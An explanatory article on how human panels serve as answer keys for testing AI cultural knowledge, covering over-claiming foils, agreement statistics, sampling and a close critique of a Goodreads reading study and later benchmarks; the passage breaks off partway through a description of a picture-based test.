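# Human panels as ground truth for AI cross-cultural understanding

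## What a human panel can measure about cultural knowledge

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a human panel is a group of people whose answers or ratings represent what a cultural group knows or thinks. Researchers turn the panel's replies into an answer key, or ground truth, and score an AI system by how often its answers match. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the aim is to find out whether a model that does well on American questions also knows what people in Denmark or Nigeria know. Psychologists, anthropologists and survey researchers used panels long before AI researchers did, and much of the evidence on how panels go wrong comes from their work.

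Some panels judge an AI system directly. In *DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025), 63 native Danish speakers gave several models tasks that required cultural awareness, and the study measured how often the speakers accepted the replies across 1,038 exchanges. Other researchers fix the questions and answers beforehand so that they can give every new model the same test. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), part of a series of public competitions in language processing, gave competing teams questions about everyday knowledge across languages and cultures, some of them multiple-choice.

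*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, found that none of the papers it covered tried to define culture, so it grouped them by the kinds of data they used as proxies for cultural differences. The proxy is often a country or a native language. When it is language, a "Danish" panel means a group of native Danish speakers, who may differ in region, age and class.

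### Why researchers ask people

Much everyday knowledge goes unwritten because everyone nearby already has it. An encyclopaedia gives the ingredients of a festival dish but is much less likely to record what a ten-year-old takes to school for lunch, or how late a dinner guest can arrive before the host minds. When such details are written down, they are scattered through novels, advertisements and forum posts, and a reader who doesn't already know them will have trouble telling what is usual from what is odd. No reference work can supply the correct answers, so researchers ask people who live in the place being studied.

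This argument has limits. Several teams in the SemEval competition attached web search or a searchable knowledge base to their models, which makes sense only if a fair amount of everyday knowledge is online. But a web page that describes a custom seldom gives the share of people who keep it or have heard of it, so someone has to count them.

Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExCAM* that counting cultural errors by hand is slow and expensive. They propose an automatic metric that finds, rates and explains these errors in a model's text. This may save a good deal of labour, but someone still has to check the metric's output against the judgements of people from the culture.

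### Five questions about one dish

Surströmming is tinned, fermented Baltic herring from northern Sweden. It smells very strong, and people traditionally eat it from late August, often outdoors. It is a culture-specific item, meaning a word, object, practice or reference that members of one culture know and outsiders may not. A researcher could ask a Swedish panel at least five different things about it.

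| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Have you heard of surströmming? | Familiarity: having met a thing before and recognising it, whether or not one can explain it |
| What is it? | Factual knowledge: being able to identify the thing |
| What does it signify when a host serves it? | Interpretation: saying what a thing means, implies or is used for in its cultural setting |
| Do you approve of serving it? | Endorsement: agreeing with a practice, belief or norm oneself, as distinct from knowing that others hold it |
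| Do most people here know it? | Group-level judgement: an answer about what the group knows, believes or values |

A panelist's answer to one question may not predict their answers to the others. A teenager in Stockholm may have watched videos of foreigners gagging over an open tin of surströmming and still not know which fish is inside. An outsider who has read about the fermentation can define the dish correctly but miss that a host who opens a tin for a newcomer is probably teasing. A Swede who understands all of this may refuse to have it in the house. Someone from a northern village where everybody knows the dish may overestimate how well southerners know it.

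These differences matter when scoring an AI system. If 90 percent of the panel have heard of surströmming, it is reasonable to expect a culturally informed system to know the word. But that figure can't be used to check the system's account of what the dish signifies, because the panel wasn't asked about that. Using endorsement causes a different error. If researchers build the answer key from what panellists approve of, a system that correctly reports the habits of a minority, or of the panellists' grandparents, loses marks for ignorance when its answer only differs from the panellists' opinions.

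### Scales, shares and tests

Psychologists have mostly measured familiarity with words, and the simplest instrument is a self-rated scale. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, collected ratings of 5,553 English words on nine scales, with familiarity running from 1 to 7 and about 32 usable familiarity ratings per word. (A norm is an average that other researchers can look up.) *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* adapts the Glasgow instructions, defining a word as very familiar if one sees or hears it often and recognises it easily. The scale therefore combines frequency of contact and ease of recognition into one number, and neither requires knowing what the word means. The German study put this question to an AI model, instructing it to answer as a native speaker, whereas people are usually the ones who check the model.

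Another measure is the share of people who know an item. For words this is called prevalence, which *Features of lexical complexity* defines as the number of annotators who know the word divided by the total number of annotators. Aguasvivas, Carreiras and colleagues (2018), in *SPALEX*, measured it for some 45,000 Spanish words. In each session a participant saw 70 real words and 30 invented ones and marked which they knew, having been told that they would lose points for claiming to know an invented word. The database keeps data from 169,628 people born in Spain or Latin America, with roughly 170 judgements per word from Spaniards and 163 from Latin Americans. On average 76.5 percent of Spaniards and 72.9 percent of Latin Americans knew a word. For about 71 percent of the words, the two shares were within ten points of each other. The words with the widest gaps can be used to identify culture-specific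 items without relying on a researcher's guess about what outsiders know.

Both measures rely on people's own reports, while a knowledge test checks whether their answers are correct. For *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms* (2016), Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues started with 300 questions that American psychologists had used for over three decades and removed those tied to the United States, such as the capital of Kentucky. They kept 132 and had Spanish students type one-word answers. When asked which country uses the yen, 134 of the 294 students in the final data answered Japan and 133 answered China. If the researchers had used the most common answer as the key, Japan would have been marked correct by a margin of one student.

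A question about the yen has a right answer that does not depend on who is asked, but most culture-specific questions do not. Testing people on them is awkward because a test needs an answer key before it starts, and the panel was supposed to provide that key. Translating a test does not solve this problem either. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* (Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues, 2020) observes that general knowledge differs between countries. A translated test therefore usually needs new norms and often new questions.

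In the Spanish study, students rated each question's difficulty before answering, and the questions they rated harder on average generally had a lower share of correct answers (a rank correlation of −0.89, where −1 would mean perfectly opposite orders). Self-assessment averaged over one population can therefore put items in nearly the right order, but it is much less trustworthy for comparing people or countries.

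### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Researchers can catch part of the problem by planting foils, invented items that nobody can know. Phillips and Clancy used only invented products in a 1972 consumer survey. The standard design comes from Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*. Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories of 15, and 3 items in each category are foils. Respondents rate every item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, print a sample page on the physical sciences that lists "nebula" and "plate tectonics" alongside the invented "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax".

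In the first of the 2003 studies, any rating above 0 counted as a claim. The 137 Canadian students claimed 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the foils. In a further study, Paulhus and colleagues told some students that certain items did not exist and the rest only that certain items were very difficult. The students warned about nonexistent items over-claimed less. In another study, all 76 students knew about the foils but still claimed more when instructed to make a good impression.

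It is less clear why people over-claim. The 2003 paper treats over-claiming as self-enhancement, and students who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire did over-claim more. But Ludeke and Makransky, in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, tested 704 adults from the general community and found minimal support for the over-claiming questionnaire as a measure of misrepresentation. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* raises the possibility that people over-claim because of a feeling of knowing or a belief in their own expertise. For someone compiling an answer key, the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A false "yes" inflates the count whatever its cause, but a warning should deter someone who is bluffing more than someone who sincerely half-remembers something similar.

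Expertise may lead people to overclaim, which would be a problem for panels that ask people about their own culture. *Enhancing the comparability of self-reported knowledge using the overclaiming technique* compares 374 Czech university students, some in information technology and some in education. The technology students claimed almost twice as much familiarity with invented technology terms as the education students did. People asked about their own culture also have good reason to think they know the field, so an invented village festival may sound to them like one they ought to have heard of. One abstract about Czech students doesn't establish that the effect carries over to food and festivals, but it is a reason to include invented items, or foils, when testing insiders as well as outsiders.

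### Correcting for foils

Suppose 70 percent of a panel claim to know a real dish, and on average 20 percent claim to know the invented dishes on the same list. The simplest correction is to subtract the second figure from the first, which gives 50 percentage points. Paulhus and Harms do this for each respondent, subtracting the share of invented items claimed from the share of real items claimed, and call the result the common-sense score.

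The 50 is an index of knowledge corrected for false claims, and it is tempting to read it as "half the panel know the dish". That reading is too low if only people who do not know the dish can claim it falsely. Let K be the share who know it, and suppose 20 percent of the others say yes anyway. Then K + 0.20 × (1 − K) = 0.70, and K comes to 0.625. The choice between the two formulas can decide which of two panels comes out ahead:

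| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim the real dish | 70% | 62% |
| Claim the foils | 20% | 5% |
| Simple subtraction | 50 points | 57 points |
| Allowing false claims only from those who do not know | 62.5% | 60% |

Paulhus and colleagues used a third index, d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for separating signals from noise. It converts both rates into positions on a normal curve before subtracting: d′ = z(claims of real items) − z(claims of foils). Panel A gets 0.52 + 0.84, about 1.4, and panel B gets about 1.9. A panel that could not tell real items from foils would get 0. A companion index, c, measures how readily a panel says yes in general.

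None of these corrections helps much within a single panel. The foil rate is a property of the panel, so correcting for it lowers every real item by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The corrections can help much more when comparing groups. *Enhancing the Cross-Cultural Comparability of Self-Reports Using the Overclaiming Technique* (Vonkova et al., 2018) used data on 275,904 students in 64 countries from the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Before correction, a country's average self-rated familiarity with mathematical terms was only weakly correlated with its mathematics score (0.13). After correction, the correlation was 0.66. This is strong evidence that raw familiarity ratings are not comparable between countries. It is weaker evidence that the same correction works for cultural items such as surströmming, because there is no equivalent test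 to check those results against.

Over-claiming differs even between countries that share a language. *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023) compared 40,550 of the PISA teenagers in nine English-speaking countries, counting the parts of the United Kingdom separately. The list had 16 terms, three of them invented: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Teenagers in the United States and Canada over-claimed most and those in Scotland least, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Boys over-claimed more than girls in all nine countries.

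The same study shows how easily foils can go wrong. Many pupils in the middle of the range claimed to know "proper number" but neither of the other foils, and the researchers thought some might have misread the term. They had also limited the study to English-speaking countries because they doubted that the invented terms would work in translation. *Vocabulary overclaiming* adds two general objections. The choice of foils can change how many people claim to know them, and no number of foils can test whether someone who claims to know a real item actually does.

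Researchers can still write foils for a particular culture. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* describes a 36-item questionnaire that includes both the biblical "Cain and Abel" and the invented "Journey of Aruk". The Bible has a fixed text, so anyone can confirm that Aruk is not in it. But an invented regional dish is a riskier foil, because some village may actually cook it.

### What agreement statistics add

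When panellists label the same items, researchers usually report an agreement statistic, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 dishes as known in their region and 10 as unknown, and their marks match on 86. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still have matched on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two raters, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance, which here gives (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. If each had marked half the dishes as known, the same 86 matches would give a kappa of 0.72.

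Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means raters agree less than they would by chance.

A reported figure may describe individuals or averages, so it is worth checking which. Duñabeitia and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for which questions their students got right. This describes the average over all 294 students, and averages over so many people are bound to be stable. The value for a single student, calculated from the same published test result, is about 0.47. Another panel of the same kind and size would therefore very probably find the same questions hard, but one student's results are a poor guide to another's.

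Agreement among panelists does not establish that an answer is true, since a panel can agree on a mistake. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it may come from careless raters, a badly worded question or a custom that varies from place to place. Cultural consensus theory is one attempt to improve on a single agreement score. Its models use patterns of agreement to infer both the group's answers and how much each person knows.

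### Kinds of sample

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. PISA comes close to this. Its organisers pick schools at random, giving larger schools a larger chance, and then pick around 35 pupils at random within each. Because they know these chances, they can weight the answers and calculate a margin of error for 15-year-olds in school, leaving aside those who do not take part.

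A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach. Scott and colleagues advertised on a psychology department's web page, and their 829 raters were on average about 22 years old and 72 percent women. SPALEX, which had more than 200,000 participants before exclusions, was also a convenience sample because people found it through a publicity campaign and friends who had posted their scores. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that comes from how people were recruited. A quota sample, common in commercial online panels, falls between a convenience sample and a probability sample. The recruiter takes volunteers until the numbers for age, sex or region match the census. This balances the sample on those traits but not necessarily on others.

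How much it matters who is on the panel depends on the question. If nearly every adult in a country would answer the same way, thirty students are enough. But answers to a question about surströmming, Swedish fermented herring, probably vary with region and age, so thirty students in Stockholm could agree with one another and still produce a misleading answer key.

### Three problems in scoring AI systems

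The makeup of the panel is the first thing to check in any study that scores an AI system against one. If a system scores differently for two countries, the difference may come from the system or from the panels, for example if researchers asked students in one country and older city-dwellers in the other.

How researchers handle disagreement within a panel is harder to see from outside, because they usually do it before publishing a score. They may keep the majority's answer, accept several answers or drop the question, and each choice changes what a correct answer means. If a third of a panel answers differently from the rest, those panelists may be mistaken, or they may come from a part of the country where the custom is different.

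The remaining problem is that a study may mistake recognition for understanding. "Do you know this?" is quick to ask and the answers are easy to count, but the over-claiming research gives good reason to distrust them. Even an honest yes shows only that the person is familiar with the item. To test whether an AI system understands what an item means to the people who use it, researchers need a panel that has explained that meaning.

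## Readers in three countries mark what they do not understand

A familiarity questionnaire covers only the items a researcher thought to include. Another approach is to have people read a text and mark whatever they do not understand. Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Reading between the Lines*, did this with readers in India, Mexico and the United States, using English-language book reviews from Goodreads. They wanted to know how much of what people fail to understand is cultural, and whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, could identify those passages in advance.

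Saha and colleagues were looking for culture-specific items, a term Javier Franco Aixelá introduced into translation studies in 1996. The translation scholar Peter Newmark sorted such items into five kinds: ecology, material objects, social life, customs and institutions, and habits and gestures. Saha and colleagues added language itself (idioms, slang, jokes) and a category for everything else. One of their examples is "golden arches", which an American will recognise as McDonald's but someone with no experience of fast food may not. Whether an item is culture-specific depends on the reader, so a list for Indian readers will differ from one for Mexican readers.

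### Choosing the reviews

The researchers asked GPT-4o to name the most famous authors from Ethiopia, India and the United States, then randomly selected about 3,100 reviews of those authors' books, each 50 to 200 words long. GPT-3.5, an older model, listed the culture-specific items in each review that readers in the three panel countries might not know. It found such items in almost every review. The researchers then randomly selected 57 reviews with at least one such item: 14 of Ethiopian books, 18 of Indian and 25 of US.

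The country here is the book's, and the reviewer could be from anywhere. One review in the paper's appendix complains that *Cutting for Stone*, Abraham Verghese's novel set largely in Ethiopia, has flat characters and overlong descriptions of medical procedures. A reader can follow that complaint without knowing anything about Ethiopia, which may be why readers in all three countries found the reviews of Ethiopian books easiest to understand.

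### Three pilots

In the first pilot, six researchers from India, Ethiopia and the United States read one review and marked the culture-specific items they did not understand, given their cultural background. Together they marked 13, including "Harlequins", "gateway book" and "purple for my taste". The question was hard to answer because participants had to guess which culture the review came from, and then decide what people from their own culture would generally know. They also had trouble telling whether they didn't know something because of their culture or for some other reason. For example, a reader may never have heard of Harlequin romances because nobody sells them in the country where they grew up, or because they don't read romances.

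For the second pilot, the team dropped culture from the question and asked three participants what they found hard or unfamiliar in five reviews each. The participants found this question more natural, but they also marked spelling mistakes and difficult vocabulary, and they disagreed about how much text to mark. One reviewer had asked whether "sustainable air conditioning" existed. Two participants marked only that phrase, and the third marked the entire review in two long stretches.

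For the last pilot, the team recruited 13 people from India and the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They read one review in Google Forms. Some marked nothing, some marked everything, and a few marked the author's name and the book's title. The team kept the personal question but moved to Label Studio, a program for highlighting text.

Changing the question made the panel's job easier because participants no longer had to say which of their difficulties were cultural. Someone else had to decide that afterwards.

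### The main study

Fifty people completed the main study through Prolific: 8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States. They worked in batches of 12 reviews, which took about 30 to 40 minutes and paid £7.50 to £8. In each review, they highlighted passages where they thought an explanation would help and rated each passage as completely, very or somewhat unfamiliar. "Somewhat unfamiliar" meant something they had met occasionally and understood at a basic level, so a highlighted passage is not always one the reader failed to understand. An unmarked passage doesn't prove understanding either, because the study relied on self-report and had no foils.

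The researchers collected 761 responses and discarded the inconsistent ones, in which a person reported difficulty but marked nothing, or reported no difficulty but marked something. This left 668 responses. GPT-4o then sorted the marked passages into cultural and non-cultural and grouped those that referred to the same thing, so "Muir woods" and "John Muir?" counted as one item.

The main results cover 611 evaluations, each of which is one person's reading of one review. In 312 of them (51 percent), the reader marked nothing as hard. In 200 (33 percent), the reader marked at least one passage that GPT-4o classed as cultural. In the remaining 99, the reader marked only passages that GPT-4o classed as hard for other reasons. Every review had at least one passage that some reader marked as hard, and 50 of the 60 reviews (83 percent) had at least one that GPT-4o classed as cultural.

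The 83 percent in the paper's abstract is easy to misread because a review counted if even one of its roughly ten readers marked something cultural. If each reader independently had only a one-in-six chance of making such a mark, 84 percent of reviews would still get at least one. With thirty readers per review, the figure would probably have been higher, even if the reviews and the readers' knowledge were no different. The 33 percent better reflects what one reader experiences. Neither number estimates the rate for Goodreads as a whole, since GPT-3.5 had screened the reviews for unfamiliar items, although the screening passed almost every review and so can't have changed the sample much.

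Saha and colleagues describe a sample of 57 reviews but report results for 60. An appendix table groups Ethiopian books with books from the United Arab Emirates, a country missing from the description of the sample, so the three extra reviews may be of Emirati books. The drop from 668 responses to 611 evaluations may come from highlights that GPT-4o classed as poor annotations, but the researchers do not say so. Removing three reviews would change the headline figure only slightly, from 83 percent to between 82 and 88 percent.

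### Home and foreign books

The same appendix table gives averages per participant, from which we can calculate how often readers from each country had difficulty. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of readings with any hard passage and the second is the share with a culturally hard one.

| Readers from | Ethiopian and Emirati books | Indian books | US books |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 41% / 23% | 57% / 34% | 70% / 48% |
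| Mexico | 22% / 12% | 57% / 38% | 55% / 39% |
| United States | 32% / 22% | 55% / 41% | 43% / 33% |

Indian readers had less cultural trouble with reviews of Indian books than with reviews of US books, and American readers showed the reverse. Mexican readers, who had no reviews of books from home, found the two about equally hard. One would expect this pattern if culture matters, but the samples are small. The Indian figures rest on about 62 readings of reviews of Indian books and 83 of reviews of US books. Even if every reading were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 16 percentage points for the Indian gap of 14 points, and about 15 for the American gap of 8. The true margins are probably wider, because the readings are not independent. The same eight people produced all the Indian ones.

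The kind of difficulty also shows less of a cultural pattern than the amount. Of the reviews American readers found hard, 74 percent of those for Indian books and 76 percent of those for US books contained a culturally hard passage. For Indian readers, the shares were 60 percent for Indian books and 69 percent for US books.

Even when reading reviews of US books, Americans marked something as culturally difficult in a third of their readings. The passages they marked most often included "Muir woods" and "a classic Heinlein female", a reference to the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Both are American, but knowing them depends on where in the country someone lives and what they read. Saha and colleagues similarly point out that culture varies within a country.

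### How far readers agreed

Saha and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among readers within each country and between pairs of countries. Mexican readers had an alpha of 0.27 on which reviews were hard at all and 0.34 on which contained culturally hard passages. For Indian readers, the values were 0.20 and 0.26. Indian readers agreed less with Americans (0.14 and 0.20) and least with Mexicans (0.10 and 0.12). American readers, however, agreed more with Indians and Mexicans than with one another.

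Agreement on particular passages was much lower:

| Readers from | All hard passages | Culturally hard passages |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Mexico | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| United States | 0 | 0.11 |

An alpha of 0.14 is much closer to chance than to agreement, so the rise in the right-hand column is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that culture-specific items are "an agreed set of items that people do not understand" within a culture. Removing the non-cultural passages could also raise agreement in any group of readers, whether or not they shared a culture, because it takes out typing errors and long words, which people mark haphazardly, and leaves many names that a reader either knows or doesn't. With a few exceptions, the 15 most frequently marked items were hard for readers in all three countries.

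Some items did divide the panels as expected. Indian readers often marked "Al Gore" and a phrase about Hemingway's Lost Generation, while Americans and Mexicans marked "topper from engineering institute". In Indian English, a topper is the top student in a class.

### GPT-4o's scores

The researchers prompted GPT-4o to act as a cultural mediator for a well-educated lover of fiction or non-fiction who had grown up in an urban part of one of the three countries. They asked it to list the culture-specific items in each review that this reader might find hard, and to categorise and explain them, but they scored only the lists. They counted an item as found if the model's passage was close enough in meaning to the panel's, according to a numerical measure of similarity.

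GPT-4o's precision was about 0.49 and its recall about 0.65. Suppose the panel's answer key contains 40 culturally hard passages, and GPT-4o lists 53 passages, 26 of which are in the key. Recall is the share of the key that GPT-4o found, 26 out of 40, or 0.65. Precision is the share of its list that was in the key, 26 out of 53, or 0.49. It missed 14 passages that readers had marked and listed 27 that they had not. F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is twice the number of hits divided by the combined length of the key and GPT-4o's list, which is 52 / 93, or 0.56.

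A model can usually raise its recall by listing more items. *Reading.help* (2025) tested a reading tool for learners of English and compared what language models expected learners to find difficult with what the learners had highlighted. With a short prompt, recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.67 across texts. A more detailed prompt produced longer lists and higher recall on every text. Recall of 0.65 therefore means little without the length of the list.

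Precision depends heavily on how many people read each review. The eight Indians read about 26 reviews each, against 10 or 11 for the Mexicans and Americans, so each review had three or four readers from every country. If a quarter of Indian readers would find a phrase hard, the chance that four of them all leave it unmarked is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. If GPT-4o then lists the phrase, the scoring counts it as an error. Saha and colleagues also suggest that some of the model's apparent mistakes were difficulties that their panel was too small to reveal. With only eight Indians on the panel, one unusual reader also has a lot of influence on the Indian key.

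The study also has no human score to compare with GPT-4o's. One could get such a score by removing an Indian reader from the panel, treating that person's highlights as predictions and scoring them against everyone else's. The readers agreed so little on particular passages that a person might well do no better than the model. Without that comparison, an F1 of 0.56 could mean either that GPT-4o was poor at the task or that the task has no stable answer.

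GPT-4o's recall was similar for all three countries, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that language models favour Western cultures. Saha said that models do "equally bad across cultures" in *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team worked. Because the answer keys were so limited, though, only a large difference between countries would have shown up.

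GPT-4o's lists for fiction and non-fiction readers from the same country overlapped more than the actual readers' lists did. Saha and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model generalises. The overlap could equally mean that changing the reader description made little difference to what GPT-4o wrote.

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025), a companion position paper, argues that fixed test sets will always find models lacking, because culture keeps changing and any group divides into smaller ones. It proposes testing whether a model can tell where cultures differ. If someone asks which side of the road people drive on, the model should be unsure, then become surer once it learns the country is Kenya. In a small trial with 25 questions and a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on only 24 percent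 of the questions for Iran and 48 percent for India and the United States. The trial measures whether a model becomes surer when told the country, which the Goodreads test leaves out, but it doesn't show whether a particular reader will understand a particular review.

### A model that helps write its own answer key

GPT-4o chose the authors, sorted the passages into cultural and non-cultural, and then took a test whose answer key came from that sorting. The design is circular because any quirk in how GPT-4o classifies passages as cultural will affect both the key and the answers, making them match more often than they should. According to the paper, the human evaluators only marked what was hard, although the university's article says they identified the cultural passages.

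GPT-4o's measured accuracy as a mediator depends on how the panel's difficulties are sorted. The panel marked 245 distinct items as hard, and GPT-4o classed 116 of them as cultural. When Saha and colleagues pooled the lists that GPT-4o had made as a mediator, 96 of its items matched something the panel had found hard, 70 in the cultural group and 26 in the other. The percentages they report imply that the pooled list also had about 116 items, so about 60 percent of it was correct if only cultural difficulties count, and 83 percent if any difficulty does. The difference is the 26 items that GPT-4o called cultural as a mediator but non-cultural when it sorted the panel's items.

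One of these was "topper". The researchers describe it as a colloquial term common in India, and the university's article uses it to illustrate what a cultural reference is. But GPT-4o had sorted it as non-cultural, so when it later listed the word for foreign readers, this was counted as an error. "Curmudgeon" and "chauffeur" went into the key as cultural. Some labels also change within the paper. *The Oath of the Vayuputras*, the title of an Indian novel, is non-cultural in one table and cultural in another. The circularity may have raised GPT-4o's score overall, but its careless sorting lowered the score in cases like "topper".

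To check the sorting, Saha and colleagues had two linguists review the categories. Two graduate students, one in linguistics and one in computer science, then each judged 120 of GPT-4o's decisions as right or wrong, with 54 in common. They gave the same verdict on the type of passage in 48 of the 54 cases (89 percent) and on the grouping in 52 (96 percent). At least one of them accepted the type in 94 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the labels are reliable, with an error of roughly 10 to 15 percent.

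The check is useful, but the percentages make it look more reassuring than it is. The published figures imply that both students accepted 45 of the 54 labels, both rejected 3, and they split on 6. Because approvals were so common, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.44. The students also saw GPT-4o's answer before giving their own, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful label. Having them sort the passages without seeing the model's labels would have been a stronger test. On sample size, Saha and colleagues reply that they were not trying to put precise limits on the problem, only to show that it was large enough to justify building reading assistants.

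There is independent evidence that circular designs favour the model that helped to make them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then graded all three models' translations into English. Each model ranked itself first. The bias is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means self-preference. It was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. When the models only wrote the texts and an independent program graded the translations, the figures shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09.

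Self-preference is less of a risk in the Goodreads study because people decided which passages were hard and GPT-4o only sorted them. The study also tested only one model, so there was no ranking to distort. Self-preference would become a serious problem if someone used the same key to compare GPT-4o with its competitors.

### People rating markers that a model has chosen

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles of people and models. They collected stories and news reports written by 12 language models in English, French and Chinese. AI agents picked out cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving or a croissant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which to keep and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each belonged to an English-, French- or Chinese-speaking context. The researchers then recruited 39 native speakers through Prolific (15 of English, 11 of French and 13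 of Chinese) to check the results. Each read eight texts with two markers apiece, said whether to keep each marker and rated its relevance to the context they knew. This produced 624 comparisons covering 178 markers.

The raters endorsed 80 percent of the model's decisions to include a marker. On relevance, pairs of raters agreed with a kappa of 0.376, and their ratings differed by 1.79 points on average. The model and the raters agreed less, with a kappa of 0.280 and an average difference of 2.09 points, though the 95 percent intervals for the two kappas overlap. The raters' agreement with each other, which the Goodreads study lacks, is a more realistic standard for the model than a perfect kappa of 1.

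Feng and colleagues pointed raters to a marker and asked for a rating, whereas the Goodreads readers had to find the passages themselves and decide where each one began and ended. So the raters' 0.376, compared with the Goodreads readers' best result of 0.14 on particular passages, doesn't show that the raters shared more cultural knowledge.

Because a model made the list, the raters saw only markers that Claude had kept. They could reject a bad marker but could not add one that Claude had missed, a limit that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The 80 percent may also be inflated, since the list included none of the markers Claude had rejected. Mixing some in would have shown whether the raters were judging the markers or just tending to say yes.

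### Newer models

As of December 2026, no rerun of the Goodreads test with a current model appears to have been published. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) cites the study but deals with newly coined words. The nearest equivalent is *JuICE* (2026), which tested whether models can find cultural and linguistic mistakes in AI-written stories, ideas and advice. Its 44 native speakers, from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, marked mistakes about their own culture, whereas the Goodreads readers marked anything unfamiliar, whichever culture it came from. In one *JuICE* story, the scent of jasmine stood for peace, but Indonesian readers are more likely to connect it with funerals and spirits.

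Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at locating the mistakes, with an F1 of 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.44. These scores can't be compared with the 0.56 of GPT-4o, a much older model, because the tasks and the rules for matching passages are different. The models were better at finding factual errors than at noticing that a response had left out something essential. The six best found only 19 to 31 percent of those omissions.

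Models also helped to build this answer key. Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked each response, and a mistake entered the key only if every human who checked it agreed. *JuICE* recorded who had found each mistake, so the researchers could rescore the models using only the mistakes that people had found. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.46. Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google, had the best F1 on this smaller key, 0.26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 0.25.

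F1 fell partly because a real mistake that only a model had found now counts as a false alarm. That penalises models that list many mistakes more than those that list few, such as Gemma and Claude. The drop in recall is better evidence that the full key favoured models related to those that helped write it. *JuICE* also used a model to sort the mistakes into categories, and compared its choices with human labels on 191 examples. Kappa was 0.56 between model and human, against 0.59 between humans. This comparison is more informative than asking people to approve labels they have already seen.

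Training does not remove all disagreement within a community. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to mark the cultural elements in illustrated AI-written stories about living with diabetes. The participants first practised on 20 stories for a week, then met to discuss their disagreements. Their marks on the main set of stories still differed in places, and the researchers devoted one of each community's three focus groups to those cases. The discussions brought out unspoken norms, contested expectations and differences in how much weight people gave to different aspects of culture. Participants could explain their reasoning and then keep or revise their judgements, a step the Goodreads study did not include.

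The participants also rated each story as a whole from 0 to 100, and Ochieng and colleagues had five recent models, including GPT-5.5, do the same. The models' agreement with the participants varied widely by community. Their ratings followed those of the Luo participants closely (correlations of 0.82 to 0.89) and those of the Hausa participants fairly well (0.67 to 0.80). For the AmaXhosa stories, no model's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the participants'. For the Xichangana stories, from Mozambique, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the participants'. Those stories were in Portuguese and the rest in English, so language may account for some of the difference. Each community was also represented by only about four people.

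## Recognising a concept versus interpreting it: picture tests and an Igbo benchmark

The Goodreads readers marked what they found unfamiliar, but nobody tested how they interpreted the rest. Other researchers have tried to measure familiarity and interpretation separately, some with photographs and others by asking the same question in two formats.

### Learning a concept from a description

*CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,060 yes-or-no questions for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Each question asks whether a photograph contains a certain thing, such as a noken, a knotted or woven Papuan bag that people hang from the head to carry goods and children. Speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin had supplied the concepts for earlier datasets, and the researchers kept those with Wikipedia pages in the fewest languages.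 When the right answer is no, the photograph shows something similar. One question about injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, comes with a picture of ugali, a stiff East African porridge.

To test how people use an explanation, the researchers recruited English speakers from outside the cultures concerned. For each of ten concepts, a participant went through three steps:

1. They saw the concept's name and rated their familiarity with it from 1 to 5.
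2. They received an explanation, which was a Wikipedia summary for one group, an example photograph for another, and both for the last.
3. They looked at a new photograph and said whether the concept was in it.

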